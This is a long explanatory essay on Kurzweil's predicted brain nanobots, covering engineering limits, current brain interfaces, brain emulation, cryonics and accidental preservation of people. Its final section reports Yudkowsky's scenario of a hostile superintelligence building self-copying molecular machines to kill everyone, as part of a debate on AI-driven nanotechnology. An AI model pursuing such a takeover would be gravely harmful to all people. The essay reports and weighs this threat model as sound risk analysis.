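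He later focused on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles most perception, planning and language. The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss* quotes him comparing it with a smartphone, which can expand its power 10,000-fold by using remote computers (the cloud). Nanobots would let the neocortex do the same.

Kurzweil's dates have hardly changed. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s and machine intelligence to make up most of a person's thinking in the 2030s, well before his singularity of 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he described the extra capacity as "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". In a 2024 talk quoted by NAB Amplify, he said nanobots would make the connection in the 2030s and expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. A profile by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti,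 *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), gives the early 2030s.

Descriptions of the nanobots Ray Kurzweil predicts differ greatly. In 2005 he described a robot the size of a blood cell. Miles, in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’*, reported that he expected nanobots made from strands of DNA, and RIA Novosti describes machines the size of a molecule. Silicon UK's *Google Futurologist* noted after one of his speeches that he had not explained how the nanobots would get into the brain or connect to the internet.

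Chakravorti, in *This is how robots could help us to live longer*, called the prediction the least realistic of the medical technologies he reviewed, and named safety and rejection by the body among the obstacles. He hesitated to dismiss it because Kurzweil's predictions had reportedly been right 86 per cent of the time, a figure that RIA Novosti attributes to Kurzweil himself. Success in forecasting computers is also weak evidence that a forecast about devices in blood vessels will be right.

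### From the bloodstream to a neuron

The human brain has roughly 600 kilometres of capillaries, and most neurons lie within about 20 micrometres of one. Ten billion nanobots spread evenly along them would sit 60 micrometres apart. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each nanobot would have to serve eight or nine.

However, a typical brain capillary is only about six micrometres wide, so red blood cells have to bend to get through. A robot the size of a blood cell would block the vessel if it stopped, and even a few blockages matter. In a 2019 study of mice with a form of Alzheimer's disease, white blood cells had blocked about 2 per cent of the capillaries in the cortex. When the researchers freed them, blood flow rose by roughly a quarter and the mice did better on memory tests. A nanobot would therefore need to be closer to one micrometre across and cling to the wall while blood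 flowed past.

A nanobot could instead try to leave the blood vessel. The cells of the capillary wall form a tight seal, the blood–brain barrier, which keeps out most large molecules. The gaps between the brain cells beyond it are only tens of nanometres wide. The neuroscientist David J. Linden has objected that these spaces are too small for nanobots to navigate, and a device a micrometre across would have to push cells apart or cut through them. Staying in the capillary avoids that damage but makes it harder to detect neurons' signals.

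An untethered nanobot one micrometre long would be too small to detect the voltage change when a neuron fires. That change is perhaps 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt) just outside the neuron, and it fades over about 50 micrometres. Voltage is measured between two points. An ordinary implant compares its electrode with a reference point far away, but the nanobot could compare only its own two ends, which would differ by about 2 microvolts. Random electrical noise in electrodes that small would be larger, at about 8 microvolts.

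A thin wire 50 micrometres long would recover much of the signal, though it might also catch passing blood cells. The vessel wall may not prevent recording. In 2023, researchers at Harvard and Stanford threaded a flexible probe through rat brain vessels less than 100 micrometres wide and recorded single neurons through the wall. But their probe was wired to an amplifier outside the animal, and a nanobot would have to work without that connection.

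Kurzweil's devices would also have to survive and stay in place for years in blood, where proteins stick to most foreign surfaces within seconds. Freitas and Merkle replied to Jones that engineers can prevent this. Jones answered on Soft Machines that the usual method, a coating of water-loving polymer chains, works well in the laboratory but much less well in the body, which still removes coated drug particles fairly quickly.

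Clotting may be easier to avoid. Jones pointed out that diamond-like coatings on medical implants collect mostly albumin, a common blood protein, and less of the fibrinogen that helps clots form. That is encouraging for smooth coatings on large implants, but nobody has tested such coatings on billions of small machines that partly obstruct capillaries.

### What one watt would buy

Heat would not be a problem if the ten billion devices were evenly spread and each used 100 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). Together they would use one watt, in a brain that already uses about 20. Blood flows through the brain at about three quarters of a litre a minute, so the extra watt would warm the blood by only about 0.02 °C.

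Nanobots could plausibly get the power they need from glucose and oxygen in the blood, but with little to spare. A sphere one micrometre across can absorb only the oxygen that diffuses to its surface. In capillary blood, that would yield about 300 picowatts even with a perfect fuel cell. A design that needs a thousand picowatts would have to be larger or get its energy from outside the body.

By a common rule of thumb, triggering a neuron ten micrometres away takes about 0.1 microamps for a fifth of a millisecond. At one volt, each pulse uses 20 picojoules, so the device's entire 100-picowatt supply would power only five pulses a second. Each pulse would actually need more energy, because the device's second electrode would be only a micrometre from the first and would cancel most of its effect.

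Sending data out competes for the same power. The table shows what the devices could transmit if they did nothing else.

| Energy per bit | Each device | All ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanojoule | 0.1 bits a second | 1 gigabit a second |
| 10 picojoules | 10 bits a second | 100 gigabits a second |
| 0.1 picojoules | 1,000 bits a second | 10 terabits a second |

An efficient short-range radio chip falls very roughly in the middle row. Reporting when a neuron fires, to the nearest millisecond, takes about 11 bits a second if the neuron fires once a second on average. Reporting on all 86 billion neurons would take about a terabit a second, which would use about 10 watts at the middle rate. One watt would be enough for about a tenth of the neurons.

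But a radio chip reaches that efficiency with an antenna millimetres long or more. The radio waves that implants use are centimetres long in tissue, and an antenna a micrometre long would turn almost none of its power into such waves. Infrared waves are about the right length for a device this small, but brain tissue scatters them. The nanobots would probably have to pass messages to larger relay stations, using more energy at each step. Ten steps at 10 picojoules each would cut the rate to one bit per second per device.

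The radio chip's 10 picojoules per bit could in principle fall a long way, since the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit is about three billion times lower. In 2019 Nuno Martins, Freitas and colleagues published a much more detailed design than Kurzweil's. It puts nanorobots inside neurons and beside synapses (the junctions between neurons) and adds 30 cubic centimetres of optical fibre, about two tablespoons, to carry up to 6 × 10¹⁶ bits a second. To do that on one watt, the system would have to use about 600,000 times less energy per bit than the radio chip. Optical fibre is a reasonable way to get signals through tissue, but threading that much of it through the brain is very different from sending in a few nanobots through the bloodstream.

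### Kurzweil's sources

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that scientists already had electronics that could exchange signals with neurons without touching them. Jones looked up the references for this claim and reported on Soft Machines that they did not support it.

One was a 1997 paper by Robert Weis and Peter Fromherz, of the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry in Germany. Fromherz had built transistors that could communicate with neurons in both directions, detecting when they fired and making them fire. But the neurons had to be in direct contact with the transistors, so his group grew them in a flat layer on the chip. Nobody had made the method work in a living brain, and Jones found it hard to see how anyone could. Fromherz warned that visionary dreams "should not obscure the numerous practical problems".

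The other reference was a 2001 paper by Jessica Winter and colleagues, who had attached quantum dots to the surfaces of neurons. Quantum dots are semiconductor particles a few nanometres across. The researchers suggested that later devices might control neurons through such dots, but they did not demonstrate any communication. Jones found that none of the later work citing the paper had made progress towards that goal.

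Jones checked only one passage, so this does not show that the rest of the book is equally unreliable. But the passage matters more than most because it was Kurzweil's evidence that the basic technique already existed. That claim was wrong in 2005 and is now partly true, for stimulation in animals. By 2021, one group had used magnetic fields to activate particles injected into mouse brains and stimulate neurons without wires.

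### Brain interfaces in 2025 and 2026

Working brain interfaces have improved a great deal, though most of the progress has come from devices that require surgery. The table compares some of the leading interfaces with smaller devices that are closer to Kurzweil's idea.

| Device | Recording sites | How it gets in | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, University of California, Davis | 256 | Brain surgery | A man with paralysis speaks through a computer, with about 97% of words correct |
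| Neuralink | 1,024 | A robot inserts threads through an opening in the skull | People with paralysis control computers |
| Synchron's Stentrode | 16 | Through a vein in the neck | Ten people in early trials, mostly making simple selections |
| BISC, Columbia University and partners | 65,536, with 1,024 in use at once | Surgery to lay a thin chip on the brain | Animal tests and short recordings during human operations |
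| MOTE, Cornell University | 1 | Surgery | Recorded in mice for a year |
| Cell-carried chips, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | None (stimulation only) | Injection into a vein | Stimulated neurons in mice |

Roughly a dozen people had Neuralink implants according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, though that figure may be out of date. The company's first user reached 8 bits a second when moving a cursor, close to what its engineers managed with a mouse. But keeping a device next to the same neurons is difficult, even when a surgeon puts it there. Most of his implant's threads slipped out of place within weeks, and the company had to change its software to recover the lost performance.

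The Stentrode shows that an interface can reach the brain through a blood vessel and stay there safely, at least in a few patients. But it is a metal mesh tube about eight millimetres wide in one of the brain's largest veins. A capillary is more than a thousand times narrower. A wire also connects the Stentrode to a unit in the chest that handles power and data.

Cornell's MOTE is among the smallest wireless devices to have recorded from a brain. It is about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, draws its power from light and sends data as infrared pulses. It uses about a microwatt, so ten billion of them would need 10 kilowatts. To fit Kurzweil's power budget, engineers would have to cut each device's consumption 10,000-fold and also shrink it to fit in a capillary.

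The chips from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology come closest to entering the brain as Kurzweil imagined. In work published in 2025, Deblina Sarkar's group attached light-powered chips about ten micrometres across to white blood cells that naturally move into inflamed tissue. When injected into a mouse's vein, the cells carried the chips across the blood–brain barrier to a region the researchers had deliberately inflamed. Near-infrared light shone from outside then made the chips stimulate nearby neurons. Living cells provided the transport and navigation, and light provided the power, which answers several of the objections above. However, the chips can't record, compute or communicate with one another, and the method relies on inflammation, which makes it unsuitable for a healthy brain.

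In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to a more modest project, the start-up Subsense (2026), whose announcement quotes his 2003 view that nanobots would be a significant improvement on surgical implants. Oreskovic explains that the company wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million and done some experiments on mice, but the cap it displayed was a non-working model. The cap and its computers would do the sensing and processing, so the particles are not robots. If the method works, it will support the idea of an interface without surgery.

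### Would a wider channel make people more intelligent?

Even a perfect interface might not do what Kurzweil expects. In a 2025 paper in *Neuron*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but think and act at only about 10 bits a second. They estimated similar rates for typing, speech, video games and memory contests. If thought itself is the bottleneck, most of the capacity of a faster connection to a computer would go unused. An interface that restores 8 bits a second helps a paralysed patient enormously, but a healthy person who can already type and read would gain much less.

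Kurzweil's millionfold figure doesn't remove this difficulty, because it seems to come from the falling price of computing. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes* page, he estimates that a brain does about 10¹⁴ computations a second, that $1,000 bought slightly more than this in 2023, and that by 2053 it will buy about seven million times the brain's rate. By that measure, anyone with a good computer in 2023 already had a second brain's worth of processing, but it did not make them twice as intelligent, whether or not it was wired to their brain.

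Kurzweil replies that the cloud would supply more neocortex, not just a faster way to look things up. In his account, the neocortex consists of pattern-recognising modules arranged in layers that handle increasingly abstract ideas. MIT Sloan reported his claim that an external neocortex could more than triple the number of modules a person can use. He argues that our ancestors acquired a new level of abstract thought when they gained more neocortex about two million years ago, and that a further expansion would do something similar. New layers would work alongside the old ones, so Zheng and Meister's limit on conscious thought might not apply to them.

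The corpus callosum makes this more believable than the evolutionary argument does. This bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres joins the two halves of the brain, which function as one mind when it is intact. Artificial cortex joined to the brain by as many channels could conceivably become part of the same mind. The brain can also learn to use unfamiliar signals. A cochlear implant replaces thousands of hair cells in the inner ear with about 20 electrodes, and many deaf people learn to understand speech with it.

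But 200 million channels is about 200,000 times as many as a Neuralink implant has, and the two halves of a brain develop together from before birth. Intelligence also depends on how neurons connect and what they have learned, not on size alone. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. Nobody knows how to build an artificial layer that an adult brain could use for abstract thought. Delay might also be a problem, because a round trip to a distant data centre often takes tens of milliseconds, and neurons adjust some of their connections according to timing differences of about 20 milliseconds.

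The extra intelligence might also come mostly from the computers rather than the brain. In Fortune's interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil said that the neocortex wouldn't use much of its capacity to learn things it could get from its "brain extenders". The more work the extenders did, the less the result would depend on the brain. He expected the machine part to at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same. If the two began equal, then at a doubling each year the brain would contribute about a millionth of the total after 20 years.

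By then, the artificial cortex would be a powerful AI that could presumably think without being connected to a person. Kurzweil hopes, reasonably, that the link would make AI an extension of people instead of a competitor. But an intelligence explosion would not need the link, and might well be over before engineers had solved the problems that capillaries pose for nanobots.

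## Would people be preserved as a side effect?

An intelligence explosion would still affect people even if it left their brains unconnected. In some versions of the scenario, people would survive, or at least be recorded, even though nobody had set out to save them. This could happen in four ways. Medical nanobots might keep people's bodies in repair. Machines that read brains for another purpose might end up with complete records of people's minds. Later technology might revive people who are now in frozen storage. Or machines might take people apart as they spread but keep them as information.

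These ideas imply that people could be preserved by accident, but nobody seems to have defended any of them in full as an unintended result. The roboticist Hans Moravec came close in his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, where he imagined future minds that think about history in such detail that the people in it live again. Vinge cited Greg Bear, who wrote *Blood Music*, for the speed of the changes he described ("a matter of hours"), not for the way his characters survive. The plans for deliberate preservation show how much would have to go right for it to happen by accident.

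### Repairing bodies on purpose

Freitas has designed several medical nanobots on paper. His respirocyte of 1998 is a hollow diamondoid ball about one micrometre across, filled with compressed oxygen. By his estimate, it would deliver about 200 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells. His chromallocyte of 2007 is about four micrometres long. It would enter a cell and replace its chromosomes with new ones made in a factory from a corrected copy of the patient's genome.

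The chromallocyte needs that corrected genome, a list of the cells to treat and a way out of the body afterwards. In most organs it could work from a general plan, because one healthy liver cell is much like another. In the brain, however, replacing a dead neuron with a healthy one does not bring back the connections that the old one had formed over a lifetime. To restore them, the machines would need a record of that particular brain. Recording a brain is therefore part of the problem of keeping it in repair for centuries.

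Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of progress adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Jones's Soft Machines review of a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, repeats Becker's report that Kurzweil expects anyone who lives to 2029 to have the chance of another 500 years. The date is much harder to believe than the figure of 500 years, which is reasonable if ageing stops. A healthy young adult in a rich country has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, and if that risk stayed constant, about 60 per cent of people would live another 500 years.

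Jones objects that American life expectancy is lower now than in 2005. That comparison seems to rest on figures from the pandemic, since US government statistics put life expectancy at 78.4 years in 2023, about a year higher than in 2005. But a gain of one year in 18 is only about 20 days per year, and escape velocity requires more than 365 days per year. Life expectancy at birth is also a crude measure here, because what matters is how long older people have left. Jones's stronger point is that medicine has made little progress against Alzheimer's and similar diseases, since a treatment that saved every organ except the brain would not preserve the person. The newest Alzheimer's drugs slow the decline only modestly.

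### Recording a brain on purpose

The standard account of mind uploading is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford University technical report that followed a workshop of specialists. It describes scanning a particular brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model and running the model on a computer. The operators would need to know what the brain's parts are, how they connect and how each one responds to its neighbours, but not how the brain produces thought.

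An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it did not.

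Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what scanning a dead brain would involve. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and to follow them a scanner would have to divide the brain into about 1.4 × 10²¹ boxes, each 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Cutting the brain into slices would take 1,000 machines three and a half years. After that, 1,000 electron microscopes with 1,000 beams each would need just under four years, even if they scanned only a tenth of the brain at full detail.

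Scanning a living brain from outside looks hopeless at the required resolution of about 5 nanometres. Magnetic resonance imaging cannot resolve anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, which is about 1,500 times too coarse, because water molecules drift during the scan. Each heartbeat also moves the brain, by at least 110 micrometres in cats, which is 22,000 times the required resolution.

Nanobots inside the brain would move with the tissue, so they would avoid the second problem. Sandberg and Bostrom considered a proposal to place a trillion nanobots in or on neurons and infer the wiring from which neurons fire together. They could not tell whether activity alone would reveal a person's connections and memories. The optical fibre that would carry the data out, described in the previous section, would have 41 per cent of the volume of the blood in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded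 that the prospects for scanning without destroying the brain "do not look good at present".

The other role for nanobots is to take a dead brain apart. In 1994 Merkle proposed dividing it into about 3 quadrillion cubes, each less than a micrometre across, and giving each cube to a tiny machine that would dismantle it and record the position of every atom. The work would take three years. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this would probably need much more complex technology than building things atom by atom. Building can be done with a few convenient molecules, brought in one at a time, but taking a brain apart means handling whatever is there, including large, fragile molecules that rearrange themselves when disturbed, so a world full of nanofactories would not automatically be able to read brains.

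### How far brain mapping has got

Researchers have greatly improved their maps of brain wiring, or connectomes, since 2008. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 for small animals today.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Computer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, for several worms | Reproduces some behaviours |
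| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Imaged; checking was still under way in 2025 | A few simple whole-brain models |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, for more than one fly | Reproduces parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Pieces of about a cubic millimetre | Regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Small fragments | Every neuron, but with guessed wiring |

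The human brain model is less advanced than its neuron count suggests. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has.

Mapping a human brain is still too expensive, according to the physician Maximilian Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Software traces the neurons, but people have to correct its mistakes, which can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. That costs about $1,000 per neuron, and at that price a human brain would cost $86 trillion. To map one for about a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to a cent per neuron.

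This could happen sooner than it sounds. A Google tool called PATHFINDER reduces the human checking about 80-fold. Some researchers swell brain tissue to 20 times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it. Others give each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins so that software can tell neighbours apart. Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer.

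Recording what living neurons do is harder than mapping them. Nobody has yet recorded the individual signals of every neuron in any animal's brain. The most complete recording covers about half the neurons of an immobilized worm for a few minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap between mapping and recording to persist in larger brains, so researchers will have to work out what neurons do from their appearance and the molecules they contain, which nobody can yet do reliably. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, describes a planned $100,000 grand prize, not yet won, for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain.

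Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. They could learn a great deal from such a model about how human brains work, even if it contained no one's memories. So even a well-funded project dedicated to emulating a human brain would not, at first, preserve a person.

### Is the wiring enough?

Jones doubts that uploading will work for anyone alive today. In *Your mind will not be uploaded* (Soft Machines, 2014), he accepts that researchers will probably map all the connections in a dead human brain within decades. But the map would not show what the brain's molecules and electric charges were doing when the person was alive. Modeling the brain also requires knowing how each synapse behaves. Synapses differ from one another and change with use, and nobody can measure them all in a living brain.

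Jones compares the brain with a mobile phone's processor. No two processors are identical atom by atom, yet an engineer can copy what one does without simulating its atoms, because its designers made sure that small physical differences do not affect the ones and zeros. The brain evolved without any pressure to separate its information from its physical parts in this way. Proteins that change shape do much of its processing, and the results physically rebuild the synapses. Jones therefore thinks a true simulation would have to work at the scale of molecules, far beyond any foreseeable computer. He also suggests, much more tentatively, that quantum randomness might rule out uploading in principle.

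If he is right about molecules, Drexler's computers would not help much. A brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and a standard molecular simulation updates each atom about 10¹⁵ times per simulated second. Even at one operation per update, simulating a brain at normal speed would take about 10¹⁹ cubic centimetres of the rod-logic computers described earlier. They would use about a fortieth of the Sun's output.

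But a faithful emulation may not need every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom had already discussed this as a question of "scale separation". Physicists can predict the light from a laser without following each atom, because the details average out, but they cannot do the same for turbulent water, where small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like turbulence. Most participants in their workshop expected the level of detail required to lie somewhere between the firing of neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, which is much coarser than single molecules.

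Some medical evidence supports this view. Surgeons sometimes cool patients to about 18 °C and stop their circulation until the brain shows no electrical activity, and the patients usually wake up with their long-term memories. So those memories are probably not stored in the electrical state that Jones says a dead brain lacks. Cells also replace most of the proteins in a synapse within weeks, while memories can last for decades. Lasting memories therefore cannot depend on particular molecules, although they might depend on the molecules' numbers and arrangement.

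In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the fruit fly brain from little more than its wiring and whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The model predicted reasonably well which neurons respond to sugar, which is some evidence that wiring is useful even without molecular detail. But the researchers kept most of the virtual brain silent, and because all flies feed, the test doesn't show whether such a model could capture what one fly has learned.

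Specialists are less pessimistic than Jones, but they don't all agree. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists published by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues in 2025, about 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections, and the typical respondent saw about a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain could yield an emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* is more optimistic, calling a human emulation "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* is closer to Jones, since it reports a review that found that the accuracy of a personal brain model depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure.

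Jones seems right that the brain's wiring alone is not enough to reproduce an individual, and right about the prospects for most people now alive. His claim that reproducing someone requires molecular detail is much less certain.

### Waiting for later technology

Cryonics organisations have stored several hundred people at very low temperatures. They replace the blood with a kind of antifreeze so that the tissue sets like glass instead of filling with ice crystals. Merkle's plan for dismantling a brain was meant for these patients. Computers would use a record of the brain's atoms to work out what the healthy brain had been like, and molecular machines would rebuild it.

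Soft Machines grants that glassy tissue stays almost unchanged as long as it is cold enough. Jones worries about the time between death and cooling, when the molecules are already changing, and about the damage done by cooling itself. He also asks why a future society would spend its resources on reviving these particular people. Cryonics organisations answer that they intend to do it themselves, and some set money aside for it, but that only works if the organisation and its money last long enough.

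A newer method deals with the first problem by pumping chemical fixative through the brain's blood vessels, which locks the proteins in place within minutes. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a pig brain preserved this way, after examiners found its synapses intact under an electron microscope. The company Nectome offers a related procedure to people, and its supporters say the brains could survive a power failure because they would keep at Arctic temperatures. But fixative is poisonous, so ordinary medicine could never revive a fixed brain. Somebody would have to scan it or rebuild it molecule by molecule.

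Of the four forms of the claim, cryonics requires the least to happen by accident, because the patient has already arranged to be preserved and only the technology for revival has to come from elsewhere. But only several hundred people have been preserved this way, compared with a world population of eight billion, and they were preserved because they signed up and paid for it.

### Why an accident would probably miss

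Brains rarely survive by accident. In 2024 Alexandra Morton-Hayward and colleagues catalogued more than 4,000 human brains from archaeological sites, some of them about 12,000 years old. Roughly 100 billion people have died in that time, so only about one brain in 20 million is known to have survived. Most of these are shrunken lumps that are very unlikely to contain a readable mind.

To preserve people, an unplanned process would have to read or repair the right structures precisely enough, even in people far from any laboratory or city. Something would then have to maintain the bodies or the records, perhaps for centuries. There is no particular reason to expect a process with some other goal to do any of this.

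The odds that people would be preserved depend mainly on the goal of the process. A powerful AI that cared about people would try to meet all the requirements, while an indifferent one would probably meet none. The requirements are therefore not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each a one in ten chance and multiply to get a very small number.

If people were preserved by accident, it would most likely be because machines had collected information about them for some other reason. Machines already do this on a large scale, but they collect too little. Recording which two neurons a synapse joins, and how strongly, takes about ten bytes, and a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so each person would require at least a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes). Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a recording of everything a person sees, hears and does in a lifetime would take at most about 25 terabytes,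 a fortieth as much, and most of that would describe the person's surroundings. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, everything a person deliberately expresses in 80 years would fit into about two gigabytes. An AI could use such records to imitate a person well, but not to work out the wiring of that person's brain. Moravec's future historians would have the same difficulty with people who left only letters and photographs, or nothing at all.

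Kurzweil's brain-to-cloud links would come much closer to preserving people, since they would connect to the brain itself. But engineers would design them to carry the signals the user needed, and a link could do that well for years without recording the synapses that hold a childhood memory.

A fast transformation would make accidental preservation even less likely. Merkle allowed three years to read one brain carefully, so a transformation that took three hours would have to work nearly 9,000 times as fast, on everyone at once. Replicators that consumed living things for carbon and energy would destroy the structures that a rescuer needed.

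One organism can help keep another alive without intending to. Gut bacteria, for example, make vitamin K, which helps human blood to clot, and many parasites keep their hosts alive. But these relationships evolved over long periods, in which microbes that killed their hosts too quickly often died out with them. New machines would have no such history with people, though they might still end up depending on them.

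### When machines might keep people anyway

A process that needed what was in people's heads would have a reason to read them accurately, but it would not need everyone. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined an economy run by brain emulations and expected most of its workers to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. The process would not need whole people either. Vinge suggested that a world of superhuman minds would still have uses for human-level ones, perhaps as components of larger systems. He wrote that some of these might be very human-like, but so single-minded that today they would be in a mental hospital. The process could keep people's skills and discard the rest, and it would have no reason to keep the skills once it had something better.

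Alternatively, someone with enough power might value the people themselves. Vinge paraphrases Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He finds the idea attractive but admits it is hard to say what the superiors would gain. Some writers on AI risk have suggested that an AI that cared nothing for human welfare might still keep records of people out of curiosity, or in case another civilisation wanted to buy them.

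Those motives could be very weak and still be enough, because storage would take so few resources. A petabyte for each of eight billion people is 8 × 10²⁴ bytes, several hundred times as much as all the world's storage devices can hold today. In his 1959 lecture, Feynman allowed 125 atoms for each bit. At that density, a civilisation with mature nanotechnology could store everyone's records in about 160 kilograms of material. This is the best argument for unplanned survival, and it weakens the assumption that an indifferent AI would leave nothing of us. But scanning would take far more resources than storage, and would have to happen before the brains were destroyed. If someone did the scanning because they wanted the records, preservation would no longer be a side effect.

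In Bear's *Blood Music*, the intelligent cells have two reasons to preserve people. They have to understand people in order to live in them, and they come to take an interest in them. Vergil Ulam, the biotechnologist who made the cells, injects himself with them when his employer orders him to destroy them. They explore and improve his body, and they learn what he is because he is the world they live in. They keep the memories of the people they later absorb, and even invite one infected scientist to join them willingly. A replicator that needed only carbon would have neither reason to save anyone.

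### Would a copy be the same person?

Every form of preservation described here produces a copy, except continuous bodily repair and perhaps some kinds of cryonic revival. Sandberg and Bostrom rank emulations by levels of success. An "individual brain emulation" has most of a person's memories and skills. Continuing that person's existence is a separate, higher level, which they set aside because nobody knows how to test for it.

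If a scan left the original person unharmed, there would be two people with the same memories, and it would be odd to tell the one still in the scanner that she could now die without losing anything. The forum essay *Head in the Cloud* concludes that a mind is a particular thing tied to a particular brain, so an upload captures at most some of a person's abilities. The philosopher Wang Huaping argues that if the upload is not conscious, its survival is worthless to the person, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me".

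Many philosophers disagree. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, character and plans, and that it may matter very little whether the result is strictly the same person. Others hope to avoid the problem by having machines gradually replace a living brain, one neuron at a time. Moravec described such a procedure in the 1980s. It feels less like dying because there is no moment when the original stops and a copy begins, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this may not settle whether the person survives. Parfit imagined changing one person into another by small steps, and the people at the start and end were plainly different.

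Someone who accepts Parfit's view can count scanning and absorption as survival if the record is good enough, but on Wang's view even a perfect archive of humanity would save nobody. Only machines that kept the living brain working would preserve people.

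## Could a very capable AI build nanobots quickly?

Most of the machines described so far would take people decades to build at the present pace, if people could build them at all. Many writers on AI now expect AI to overtake human researchers first and then invent nanobots, or something better.

### Why the order changed

Joy and Minsky expected molecular machines to come first and supply the computing power for superhuman intelligence. In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo still considered that order possible. His *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* includes nanofactories among the developments that might come before advanced AI. He thought they could make most manufactured goods much cheaper, but his list also contains a reason to doubt that this would do much for AI. His impression was that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together make up less than half the cost of computing.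 Even if all three became free, computing would still cost more than half as much as before, unless the factories also made better chips.

AI has since advanced without any nanofactories. Its chips are made in conventional plants, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that production roughly doubles every year.

By late 2026, AI companies were reporting that their systems did a substantial share of AI research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

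Both companies have an interest in these claims, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Help Net Security reported that over half of the OpenAI system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

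AI research is also unusually easy to automate because nearly all of it happens inside computers, so automating it would be only weak evidence that AI could automate chemistry.

### The case for speed

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a short version of the case from Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop still more powerful successors. She thinks that a year or two into this process, they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies" such as molecular nanotechnology.

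In 2022 Yudkowsky described the least he would expect from a hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It would design self-copying molecular machines that spread around the world and kill everyone at about the same time. He is confident that such machines are possible because cells exist and because *Nanosystems* analyses machines stronger than cells. Folded proteins keep their shape mostly through weak forces, and he thinks that machines held together by covalent bonds throughout could be to bacteria what aeroplanes are to birds.

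In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect much of an AI's power to come from advancing science and technology, whichever technologies those turn out to be. An online supplement to the book, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, concedes that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many inventions of the next hundred years, but adds that scientists have predicted some inventions decades or centuries early.

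Drexler also expects AI to be decisive, but he describes a longer process. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he recalls proposing in 1981 that engineers learn to design proteins and use them as the first molecular machines. Progress in protein design was disappointing for 40 years, until AI removed the obstacle. He writes that the chain of developments still ahead "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine the speed of progress.

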